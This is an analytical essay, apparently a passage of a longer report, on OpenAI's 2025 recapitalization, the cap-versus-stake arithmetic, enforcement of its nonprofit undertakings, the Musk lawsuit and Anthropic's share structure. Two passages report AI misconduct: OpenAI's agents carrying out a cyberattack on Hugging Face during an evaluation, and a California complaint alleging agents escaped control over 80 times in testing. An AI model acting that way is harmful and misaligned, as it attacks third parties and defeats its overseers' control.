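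OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the PBC's stock at the closing, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. All of them now own the same type of stock, with no cap. The Foundation also has separate Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with what came before:

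| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% (reported), plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% (reported) | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
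| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

Lévesque concludes that the leading AI companies all "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal structure. The loss of OpenAI's profit cap fits that view, but the nonprofit's continued control fits it less well, because the Delaware Department of Justice credits that control to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could intervene because she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the department identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". If OpenAI had been an ordinary PBC in 2024, she would have had no such role, and its board and shareholders could have dropped the cap by themselves.

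### The cap compared with the stake

Let R be the total returns that OpenAI's business ever produces for all its owners, and let C be the sum of all the investors' and employees' caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit received R − C once returns passed C. With the stake, it receives 0.26R. The cap gives the public more when

R − C > 0.26R, so 0.74R > C, so R > 1.35C (approximately).

OpenAI has not disclosed C. If investors had put in $100 billion with an average cap of ten times their money, C would be $1 trillion, and the two arrangements would pay the following:

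| Total returns (R) | Nonprofit receives under the cap | Nonprofit receives with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The stake is better for the public if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but the cap is far better if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income. Which was worth more in 2025 depends on the odds of that extreme outcome. Suppose OpenAI returns either $500 billion or $20 trillion. If the chance of the larger figure is one in ten, the cap is worth $1.9 trillion on average and the stake about $640 billion. If the chance is one in a hundred, they are worth almost the same, at $190 billion and $181 billion, and at longer odds the stake is better.

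This comparison leaves out several things:

- Investors had different caps and would have reached them at different times. The nonprofit could have started to collect from the earliest investors before total returns reached C, which makes the cap somewhat better than the formula suggests.
- The nonprofit also had an ordinary interest of about 2 percent under the old structure, by press reports. This would have given it some money early on, but it doesn't change the point at which the cap overtakes the stake, because beyond the caps the nonprofit received everything anyway.
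- Neither C nor the 26 percent stays fixed. Each new investor would have added another cap to C, and the 100-fold cap was due to rise every year. New shares dilute the Foundation in the same way. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and if all of that bought new shares, the Foundation's holding fell to about 22.3 percent, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates. The cap then gives more once R passes 1.29C.
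- The formula ignores timing. The Foundation can sell shares now, while profits above the caps might not have arrived for decades.

It also leaves out the warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional stock, and the amount grows with the price. The warrant therefore pays in roughly the same circumstances as the cap did. OpenAI describes the extra stock as "significant" but has not said how much it would be. In the example above, with $5 trillion in returns, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26 to 80 percent to match the cap. A warrant that large would be very surprising, because it would leave the other shareholders with about as much as they had under the caps.

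### Whether the exchange was justified

OpenAI's main reason for the change was that it needed money and the cap made it harder to raise. In a 2025 court filing quoted in the April letter, OpenAI said that some investors in its latest rounds had insisted on the right to withhold money they had promised if it failed to simplify its capital structure, and others on the right to take their investment back with interest. OpenAI also said in the filing that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares to potential hires. Altman told reporters in May 2025 that demand for AI tools was much higher than OpenAI had expected, and that more capital would let it buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

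Not For Private Gain answered that competitive advantage is not a charitable purpose. OpenAI's competitors are not charities, and its structure was always going to put it at some disadvantage in raising money and hiring staff. An advantage over those competitors helps humanity only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI first. The letter argued that the best reason to believe this was OpenAI's duty to put humanity ahead of its investors, which the plan would remove.

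That argument is strong against the plan of December 2024 but weaker against the deal OpenAI made. An AI developer that can't raise money soon falls behind, and a charity that controls a minor developer has little influence over AGI and a claim on profits that will never come. The directors could reasonably have decided that a smaller share of a much larger company would serve the mission better. But nothing OpenAI has published shows that investors would have refused a simpler cap, such as the same multiple for everyone.

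OpenAI also argued that the cap was outdated. Its May 2025 announcement said the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in a world with many. If several companies build AGI, competition should keep prices down, and no single company will earn a windfall. But investors had little to gain from removing caps that were never going to matter, so their insistence suggests that at least some of them thought the caps might matter. Or they may simply have disliked an unfamiliar instrument that was hard to value and sell.

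The benefit OpenAI emphasized most was immediate money for the nonprofit. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a real gain, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited 20 years for money that could save lives today, and might never have received any.

The April letter objected that the nonprofit was receiving this money in exchange for another valuable interest, not as a reward. The nonprofit needed to know what its old interest was worth, and the public still can't tell. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that the stake and the warrant together were unlikely to match the expected value of what the nonprofit had before. To check this, outsiders would need to see the caps, the terms of the warrant and the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors, and OpenAI has published none of them.

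Delaware's attorney general hired its own financial adviser to check the price: Moelis & Company, the investment bank from the dispute over founders' agreements. But a price can be fair by a banker's standards and still leave the public far worse off in the outcome the cap was designed for. Bankers value a claim by the same arithmetic that O'Keefe and colleagues apply to the Windfall Clause, so if investors think returns of $20 trillion are very unlikely, a claim on most of that money is cheap. A company can therefore buy back a promise of distant profits cheaply if it acts before the windfall becomes likely.

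The exchange also changed the nonprofit's incentives. Altman said in a 2021 interview that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely", and the cap removed that incentive for investors who had reached it. Every shareholder, including the Foundation, now gains from every further dollar of profit. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's growth. Not For Private Gain raises a particular concern about the warrant's deadline. If the share price has to rise tenfold within 15 years, the charity that is supposed to stop a dangerous release has a financial reason to allow it.

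### What the restructuring agreements require

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents contain largely the same conditions, about 20 in all.

The strictest rule requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The rule is in the PBC's charter, as section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute allows. For these decisions only, it replaces a PBC's usual balancing duty with a ranking like the one OpenAI's LLC had.

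The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee enforces this rule. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but can observe all the PBC's board meetings.

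Other conditions protect the nonprofit's control. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create new shares that can vote for directors. But Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's charter that two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

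The California memorandum does not specify how OpenAI must share its gains. The PBC does not have to pay a dividend, give away any part of its profits, or keep its prices affordable. The Foundation does not have to keep a minimum share of the company, and the company can dilute the Foundation's stake by issuing more common stock. If the PBC makes $100 billion and reinvests all of it, the Foundation has no right to any cash. Like Microsoft, it would own shares that are probably worth more.

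A few clauses come close. The nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, so any money it receives has to go to the public. The Attorney General relied partly on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit when agreeing to it, but that statement concerns a single exchange and not the profits that follow. The introduction states that the PBC will hire more people and generate tax revenue in California, but sets no target for either.

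The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a section on broadly distributed benefits. Delaware's announcement supports reading this condition as a requirement to apply the Charter as well as publish it, because it refers to "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to execute the mission. But Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company more firmly.

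The clause that could do the most to spread the gains obliges the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, AI models and other resources that it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. An ambitious board could argue that the mission reasonably requires enough computing power to offer free medical advice in every poor country. The PBC could object that this is unreasonable because it goes beyond supporting a charity's work. Such a dispute is unlikely, because almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the board of the PBC, which would bear the cost.

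The safety rule probably does not apply to profits. The memorandum ties "safety and security" to the committee's work, which is about developing and releasing models, though OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. It would be a stretch to argue that mass unemployment threatens public security and that the directors must therefore consider only the mission when they decide what to do with the money. Not For Private Gain, which favors a broad rule, criticizes this one for not explicitly covering even lobbying.

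### The first year under the agreements

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter were also on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The companies they run, Nubank and BNY, are OpenAI customers.

The nonprofit's main power is hard to use because nine people sit on both boards. If they decide as PBC directors to favor shareholders, they would have to remove themselves in their role as nonprofit directors. To address this, the agreements provide for an annual training session on the two sets of duties and require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

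OpenAI met the deadline for that second director about six weeks early, on September 9, 2026, when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano only to the nonprofit's board. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the PBC's board. The California memorandum says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" would make this change, and OpenAI's own website had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Read literally, both statements mean that an existing director would leave the PBC's board, and none did. Delaware requires only that two directors not be on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment satisfied the California requirement but calls it "the bare minimum". Still, someone with Christiano's background is a better choice for overseeing safety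 than another customer.

A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten Foundation directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, another director, all owned shares in Cerebras. An independent board might have approved the same contract, but the agreements require independence because of conflicts like this.

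The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its power comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that view, but a two-day delay to a minor model would show very little, and he did not give the public enough detail to judge whether the delays hurt OpenAI's business.

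A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI later said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. It also found no sign that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the PBC, which leaves the work to part-time directors.

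At least once a year, the PBC must also publish a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and there seems to have been no news of one since, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has met this condition. The agreements do not require the PBC to disclose in the report how much of OpenAI's gains reached the public.

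## Who can sue when the promise is broken

If OpenAI has missed the deadline for its first annual report on the mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue it, but almost nobody else can. This weakens a promise to benefit humanity, because the people it should help have very few ways to enforce it.

### Members of the public and donors

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi believes that the OpenAI Foundation is wasting charitable money meant to benefit all of humanity. To sue its directors, she would normally have to show a special interest in the charity that the rest of the public doesn't share. Courts have recognized such an interest when, for example, people eligible to live in a charitable home for the elderly objected to the trustees' plan to close it. The nurse has the same interest as eight billion other people, so a court would almost certainly dismiss her case. Even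 if she won, the court would order the directors to repay the charity or follow its purpose, and she would receive nothing.

A donor who sues a charity over how it spent her gift generally has to show that the gift came with terms. Someone who gives money to a charity outright no longer owns it, and courts usually leave the attorney general to supervise how the charity spends it. If a donor gives $10 million under a letter that reserves the money for open-source research, and the charity builds a closed product with it, a court may order the charity to follow the letter. A donor who relied only on the charity's general mission has a much harder case.

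A charity's own directors may also be able to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a medical college's trustees sue the majority, who planned to stop teaching osteopathy. The court observed that an attorney general has many other duties and may not learn of wrongdoing inside a charity. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, might be able to bring such a case if their colleagues neglected the mission. But directors seldom sue their colleagues, and the Foundation is incorporated in Delaware, whose law could complicate the claim.

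### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the closest any court has come to deciding whether OpenAI broke a promise to the public. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in a California state court early in 2024, withdrew that case, and filed another in federal court in August. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI had to use the money, and whatever it built with it, for the purpose he intended.

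Musk's two main claims before the jury were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached the charitable trust and that they had been unjustly enriched, meaning they had gained wealth that in fairness belonged to the charity. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion (Michigan Public, 2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

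Musk's best written evidence came from OpenAI's founding documents. Its 2015 corporate charter, quoted in *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), stated that the organization's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. It also committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". When Musk first sued, Roberto Tallarita, who co-wrote *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, pointed out that the words "when applicable" leave the decision to the board. He also doubted that the "founding agreement" Musk was then relying on was a real contract.

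OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce." They added that he had supported commercial structures while at OpenAI. Musk's testimony gave this some support, because he told the jury that he had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it, according to the Daily Journal. If he wanted shares in a for-profit, he will struggle to argue that his gifts ruled one out. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied in effect that the charity could have a business but not become one, comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

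On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim, so his August 2024 suit could not cover harm he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2021. By then OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, but it had not released ChatGPT or dropped the profit cap.

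The jurors answered only the questions about timing, not whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival.

The jury's verdict was advisory, which left the decision to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted it the same day and dismissed both claims "as untimely", according to Fortune (2026). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. Musk called the ruling "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The status of that appeal is unclear. The judge suggested it would be difficult to win, because the date by which he should have sued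 is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

The result settles very little beyond Musk's right to recover. Another donor could still argue that a gift to OpenAI created a trust, and the court didn't rule on whether the 2019 or 2025 restructuring was lawful. Molo was right that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He was also confident that he would have won on that question, but he represented the losing side, so that is to be expected.

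The time limit is likely to be a problem for anyone trying to enforce a promise like OpenAI's, because a company can abandon a mission gradually. A donor who sued over the profit cap in 2019 would have looked premature, since the nonprofit was still in control and there were no profits to share, but by the time the profits looked real it would have been too late to sue. California's attorney general has much longer, generally ten years for claims over charitable assets, and so could in principle sue over the 2019 restructuring until 2029.

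### The attorneys general

An attorney general can sue without showing a special interest or a conditional gift, because the office represents the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents from a charity that operates in the state and can sue if its directors divert its assets or neglect its purpose. A court can then block a transaction, order the directors to repay the charity, remove them, or transfer the assets to another charity. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* argued that Bonta has these powers over OpenAI, even though it is a Delaware corporation, because OpenAI built up its assets and does most of its work in California.

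More than 50 California labor and nonprofit groups sent Bonta that petition in April 2025, as KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported. They asked him to halt the restructuring, determine the full value of the nonprofit's assets, and transfer those assets to an independent charity. Their precedent came from the 1990s, when many nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators made them pay the full value of their charitable assets into independent foundations. The conversion of Blue Cross of California produced two foundations with a combined $3 billion or so.

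Bonta was already investigating OpenAI. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that his office had asked the company how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. He negotiated the October 2025 undertakings instead of suing over the restructuring.

The California memorandum is a signed agreement, so if OpenAI broke it, Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue for breach and ask a judge to order compliance. Delaware's Statement of No Objection is closer to a conditional decision not to oppose the deal, so Attorney General Kathy Jennings would probably rely on her ordinary powers over charities to enforce it. Both offices reserved the right to go to court. Neither document is a court order, so OpenAI would not be in contempt of court for ignoring a condition. An attorney general would first have to sue and prove the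 breach.

Some breaches would be easy to prove, because anyone can see whether OpenAI has published an annual report or how many directors sit on only one board. The rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions is much harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove what the directors were thinking, and their minutes will presumably mention the mission. A judge would also hesitate to undo the recapitalization itself, because investors have since bought shares on the understanding that their returns are uncapped, and the two attorneys general who would bring the case agreed not to object. A court is far more likely to order OpenAI to publish a report than to restore the profit cap. And since the undertakings don't require OpenAI to share its profits, an attorney general could enforce every one of them without securing any new money for the public.

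The attorneys general get more information than anyone else outside the company. The Foundation's directors must meet with their offices twice a year, and senior PBC staff must do so every quarter. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's governance rights. But the offices may not be able to make much use of this information. Tallarita describes state attorneys general as "too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit organizations", and California's office oversees more than 100,000 charities.

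An attorney general's political will may matter more than his staff. OpenAI is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but Bonta answers to California's voters. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he listed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" among the concessions. This helps the state's taxpayers but does nothing for people in other countries. An elected official has reasons to avoid driving away an industry that pays so much tax, though public anger at an AI company can push him to be tougher on it.

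People who think an attorney general is doing too little can usually only ask for more action, because courts generally won't order an attorney general to bring a case. In May 2026 a coalition wrote to Bonta asking for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition also asked him to review whether the Foundation's board was independent enough. When Musk named Bonta in his lawsuit, Bonta asked to be dismissed from the case, partly because the Eleventh Amendment protects states from many suits in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

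### Shareholders and parties to a contract

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, a PBC's shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent is worth about $17 billion. Only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could meet that threshold alone. If OpenAI listed its shares at the same valuation, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could together meet the lower threshold of $2 million. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Anthropic has filed to sell its own shares to the public. A stock market listing would probably increase the pressure for profit, but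 it would also let a small charity gain the right to sue by buying about $2 million of stock.

Shareholders would still find it hard to win, because the PBC statute broadly protects directors' decisions. They would usually sue on the company's behalf, so they would first have to ask the board to act or explain why asking would be pointless. A court could block a transaction or order the directors to reconsider, but it would seldom make them pay damages. Shareholders may also sue to get a better price for themselves, as they did in *Drakes Landing*, rather than to help the public.

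A contract avoids many of these obstacles. A party to it has to show a valid promise, a breach and a loss, and can then recover damages or sometimes get a court order making the other side perform. The loss is hard to value if a company breaks a Windfall Clause early, but easy to value once a fixed payment is due.

People who didn't sign a contract can sometimes enforce it too, as third-party beneficiaries. In California they must show that they would gain from the contract, that helping them was a motivating purpose of it, and that letting them sue fits what the parties intended. *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974) shows how hard this is when the promise concerns the public. The federal government had paid several companies to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, and the companies provided far fewer jobs than they had agreed to. Residents sued for their losses. The California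 Supreme Court held that they could not enforce the contracts, because the government had made them to improve the neighborhood as a whole and had set up its own remedies.

OpenAI's undertakings look similar. Bonta signed the memorandum "on behalf of the People of the State of California", and a court would probably decide that he enforces it for all of them. A company could easily give people the right to sue. If it promised $100 a year to every adult in Malawi and stated that each of them could enforce the promise, a judge could work out who they were and what they were owed, which would not be possible with a promise to "humanity".

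### False statements to customers and investors

Regulators can also act against a company that misleads people, without relying on a fiduciary duty or a contract. Under consumer law, they generally have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June 2026, partly on this basis. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and an order to give up improper gains, according to PPC Land (2026). On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

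Consumer law is less useful against a broken promise to share profits. A statement that AI will "benefit humanity" is too vague to prove false, and even a precise promise is not a false statement merely because the company later breaks it. If a company sincerely promises in 2027 to give away a tenth of its profits and changes its mind in 2040, it has misled nobody unless it keeps advertising the promise afterward. A regulator would have a strong case if it could show that the company never meant to pay, but the evidence would probably be in private emails.

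Under securities law, investors who sue over a false statement normally have to show that it cost them money, but shareholders rarely lose money when a company keeps profits it had promised to donate. They would be more likely to sue a company that told them it would give away 1 percent of its profits and then gave away 20 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek penalties without proving that investors lost anything, but its job is to protect investors. Ten state attorneys general have asked it to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public. An examination could expose conflicts of interest but would not make the company share its gains.

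California's suit of November 16, 2026 also concerns public safety and misleading statements. It accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that unreasonably interferes with public rights. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict control while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

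The suit makes no separate claim under the 2025 undertakings or charity law, although it concerns the kind of decision in which OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Bonta may have chosen the easier case, because to prove a nuisance he has to show what OpenAI did and how it affected the public, not what its directors were thinking. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a court impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But the suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant along with the PBC, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come from money the law already reserves for the public.

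The complaint also shows how hard it is for even a state to find out what happened inside an AI company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the complaint is accurate, a private plaintiff who had to gather evidence before filing would be in a far worse position.

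### Whether more people should be able to sue

The case for wider standing is that, under the present rules, the people who would receive the money can't sue for it, and an attorney general who can sue gains nothing personally if the public gets paid. Tallarita argues that an AI company can make its mission credible only by giving outsiders both the power to enforce it and "strong incentives" to use that power.

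Those who defend the current rules worry about opportunists, and Musk is their best example. He runs a competing AI business, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI's Chris Lehane accused him and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of a coordinated effort to undermine a competitor, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). If anyone could sue, every rival of an AI company could use the courts to read its internal documents and delay its plans. People with opposite views of what humanity needs could also sue over the same decision. Some might object that the Foundation funds medical research instead of malaria nets, and others might object if it switched. The Foundation would have to spend money meant for its charitable work on defending these lawsuits.

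This is a good reason to screen plaintiffs but a weaker one to exclude them. Whatever Musk's motives, the $150 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, not to him. His lawsuit also gave the public its best view yet of OpenAI's governance. Kolter's account of the safety committee came from the trial, and the *OpenAI Report Card* used documents from the case to describe the directors' financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI.

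California already has one way to screen plaintiffs. Its attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name while the attorney general's office keeps control of the case. A coalition with good lawyers and plenty of money could then do work that the state doesn't have the staff to do. This wouldn't help if the attorney general didn't want the case brought, because the office could refuse permission.

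Tallarita doesn't say which incentives he would offer, but the federal False Claims Act is one possible model. It lets private people sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what they recover. For a promise to share profits, a far smaller reward would be enough. If a company failed to make a $10 billion payment, a 1 percent reward would be $100 million, which would attract very capable law firms. Rewards like this suit a fixed payment much better than a duty to "benefit humanity", because they would encourage people to bring weak cases wherever the duty was vague enough to argue over.

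Tallarita also wants AI companies to disclose as much as public companies do, including their ownership, executive pay, major contracts and dealings with insiders. He concedes that no contract can specify which chief executive to hire or how to balance business against safety, and that the problem of enforcing a safety mission may have no solution. A promise to make a fixed payment is much easier to enforce than a safety mission.

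Under current law, a company can sign a contract that gives a named charity the right to sue, access to the company's accounts and money for legal fees. The contract can also set a longer time limit than the one that defeated Musk, because Delaware lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree on a period of up to 20 years for bringing claims. With a 20-year limit, a charity that discovered in 2045 that the company had been underpaying since 2030 could still recover the full amount.

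## Who can change the commitment later

A charity cannot enforce a promise in 2045 if the company lawfully cancelled it in 2035. If the promise is in a contract, the company needs the charity's consent to change the terms. If it is only in the corporate charter, the board and shareholders can together remove it, and the shareholders then keep the promised money.

### The ordinary ways out

If a charter clause that pays a tenth of a $3 trillion company's profits above a threshold to a health fund costs shareholders $150 billion, they gain about that much by repealing it. Delaware's default rules offer them several methods:

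| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Amend the charter, including to stop being a PBC | The board, then holders of a majority of the voting shares |
| Merge into a company with a different charter | The board, then holders of a majority of the voting shares |
| Convert to another legal form or move to another state | The board, then holders of a majority of the voting shares |
| Replace the directors | Holders of enough votes to win a board election |

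The health fund has no vote on an amendment, a merger or a move. Directors who support the promise can refuse to propose any of these, but shareholders can then elect directors who will propose one.

Founders can make repeal harder by requiring an 80 percent vote to remove the payment clause. Under Delaware law, repealing that requirement also takes an 80 percent vote, so a bare majority cannot remove it first. Founders can also give the fund a special share that carries the right to the payment. The fund could then veto any amendment that would worsen the share's rights, because a class of shares gets its own vote on such amendments.

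These protections need careful wording, because a merger can have the same effect as an amendment. Avatex, a Delaware company, wanted to get rid of some preferred shares with expensive rights, so it planned to merge into Xetava, a shell company it had created whose charter included no such shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1998 that one group of preferred shareholders could vote on the plan, because their voting right covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Shareholders of Warner Communications had lost a similar case nine years earlier because their charter lacked those words.

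Moving to another state has also become easier. Until August 2022, a Delaware corporation needed the consent of every shareholder to convert directly into a company in another state. It now needs a majority. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's decision to move to Nevada, although Nevada's laxer rules would protect its controlling shareholder from some lawsuits. A company that moves adopts a new charter, and the payment clause is lost unless the new charter includes it.

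Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how little notice the public may get. Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 9, 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had given up that status, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. xAI didn't announce the change, so it went largely unnoticed for 15 months. In March 2025 xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, and the combined company was not a benefit corporation either.

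Nevada generally requires a two-thirds vote to end benefit status, but that threshold offers little protection when one person controls the company. The public probably lost little of practical value when xAI ended its benefit status, since outsiders can't enforce a benefit corporation's duties. A clause promising the public a fixed share of the profits would have been much more valuable, but without special protection, the same people could have removed it from xAI's charter in the same way.

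### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has tried to take this power away from ordinary shareholders. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, divides control among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
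| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, whom Anthropic tries to keep free of any financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those appointments needs an additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote but must first notify the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president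 and a co-founder.

The founders' single Class F share controls the other three board seats and almost every other shareholder vote. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

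Under Delaware's default rules, an amendment to Anthropic's charter would therefore need approval from the board, most of whose members the Trust chooses, and then from the founders. Public shareholders can't force or prevent an amendment, even by voting together. This is much better protection against impatient investors than xAI had.

The protection depends on the directors the Trust chooses, and they don't have to do what the trustees want. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can only choose, advise and replace directors. It has also been slow to use its main power, which is choosing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty on October 7. This left three directors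 chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust, which exists to hold a board majority, therefore went without one for about five months before the company's stock market listing. There is no sign that the board split along these lines in a vote.

### Who can override the Trust

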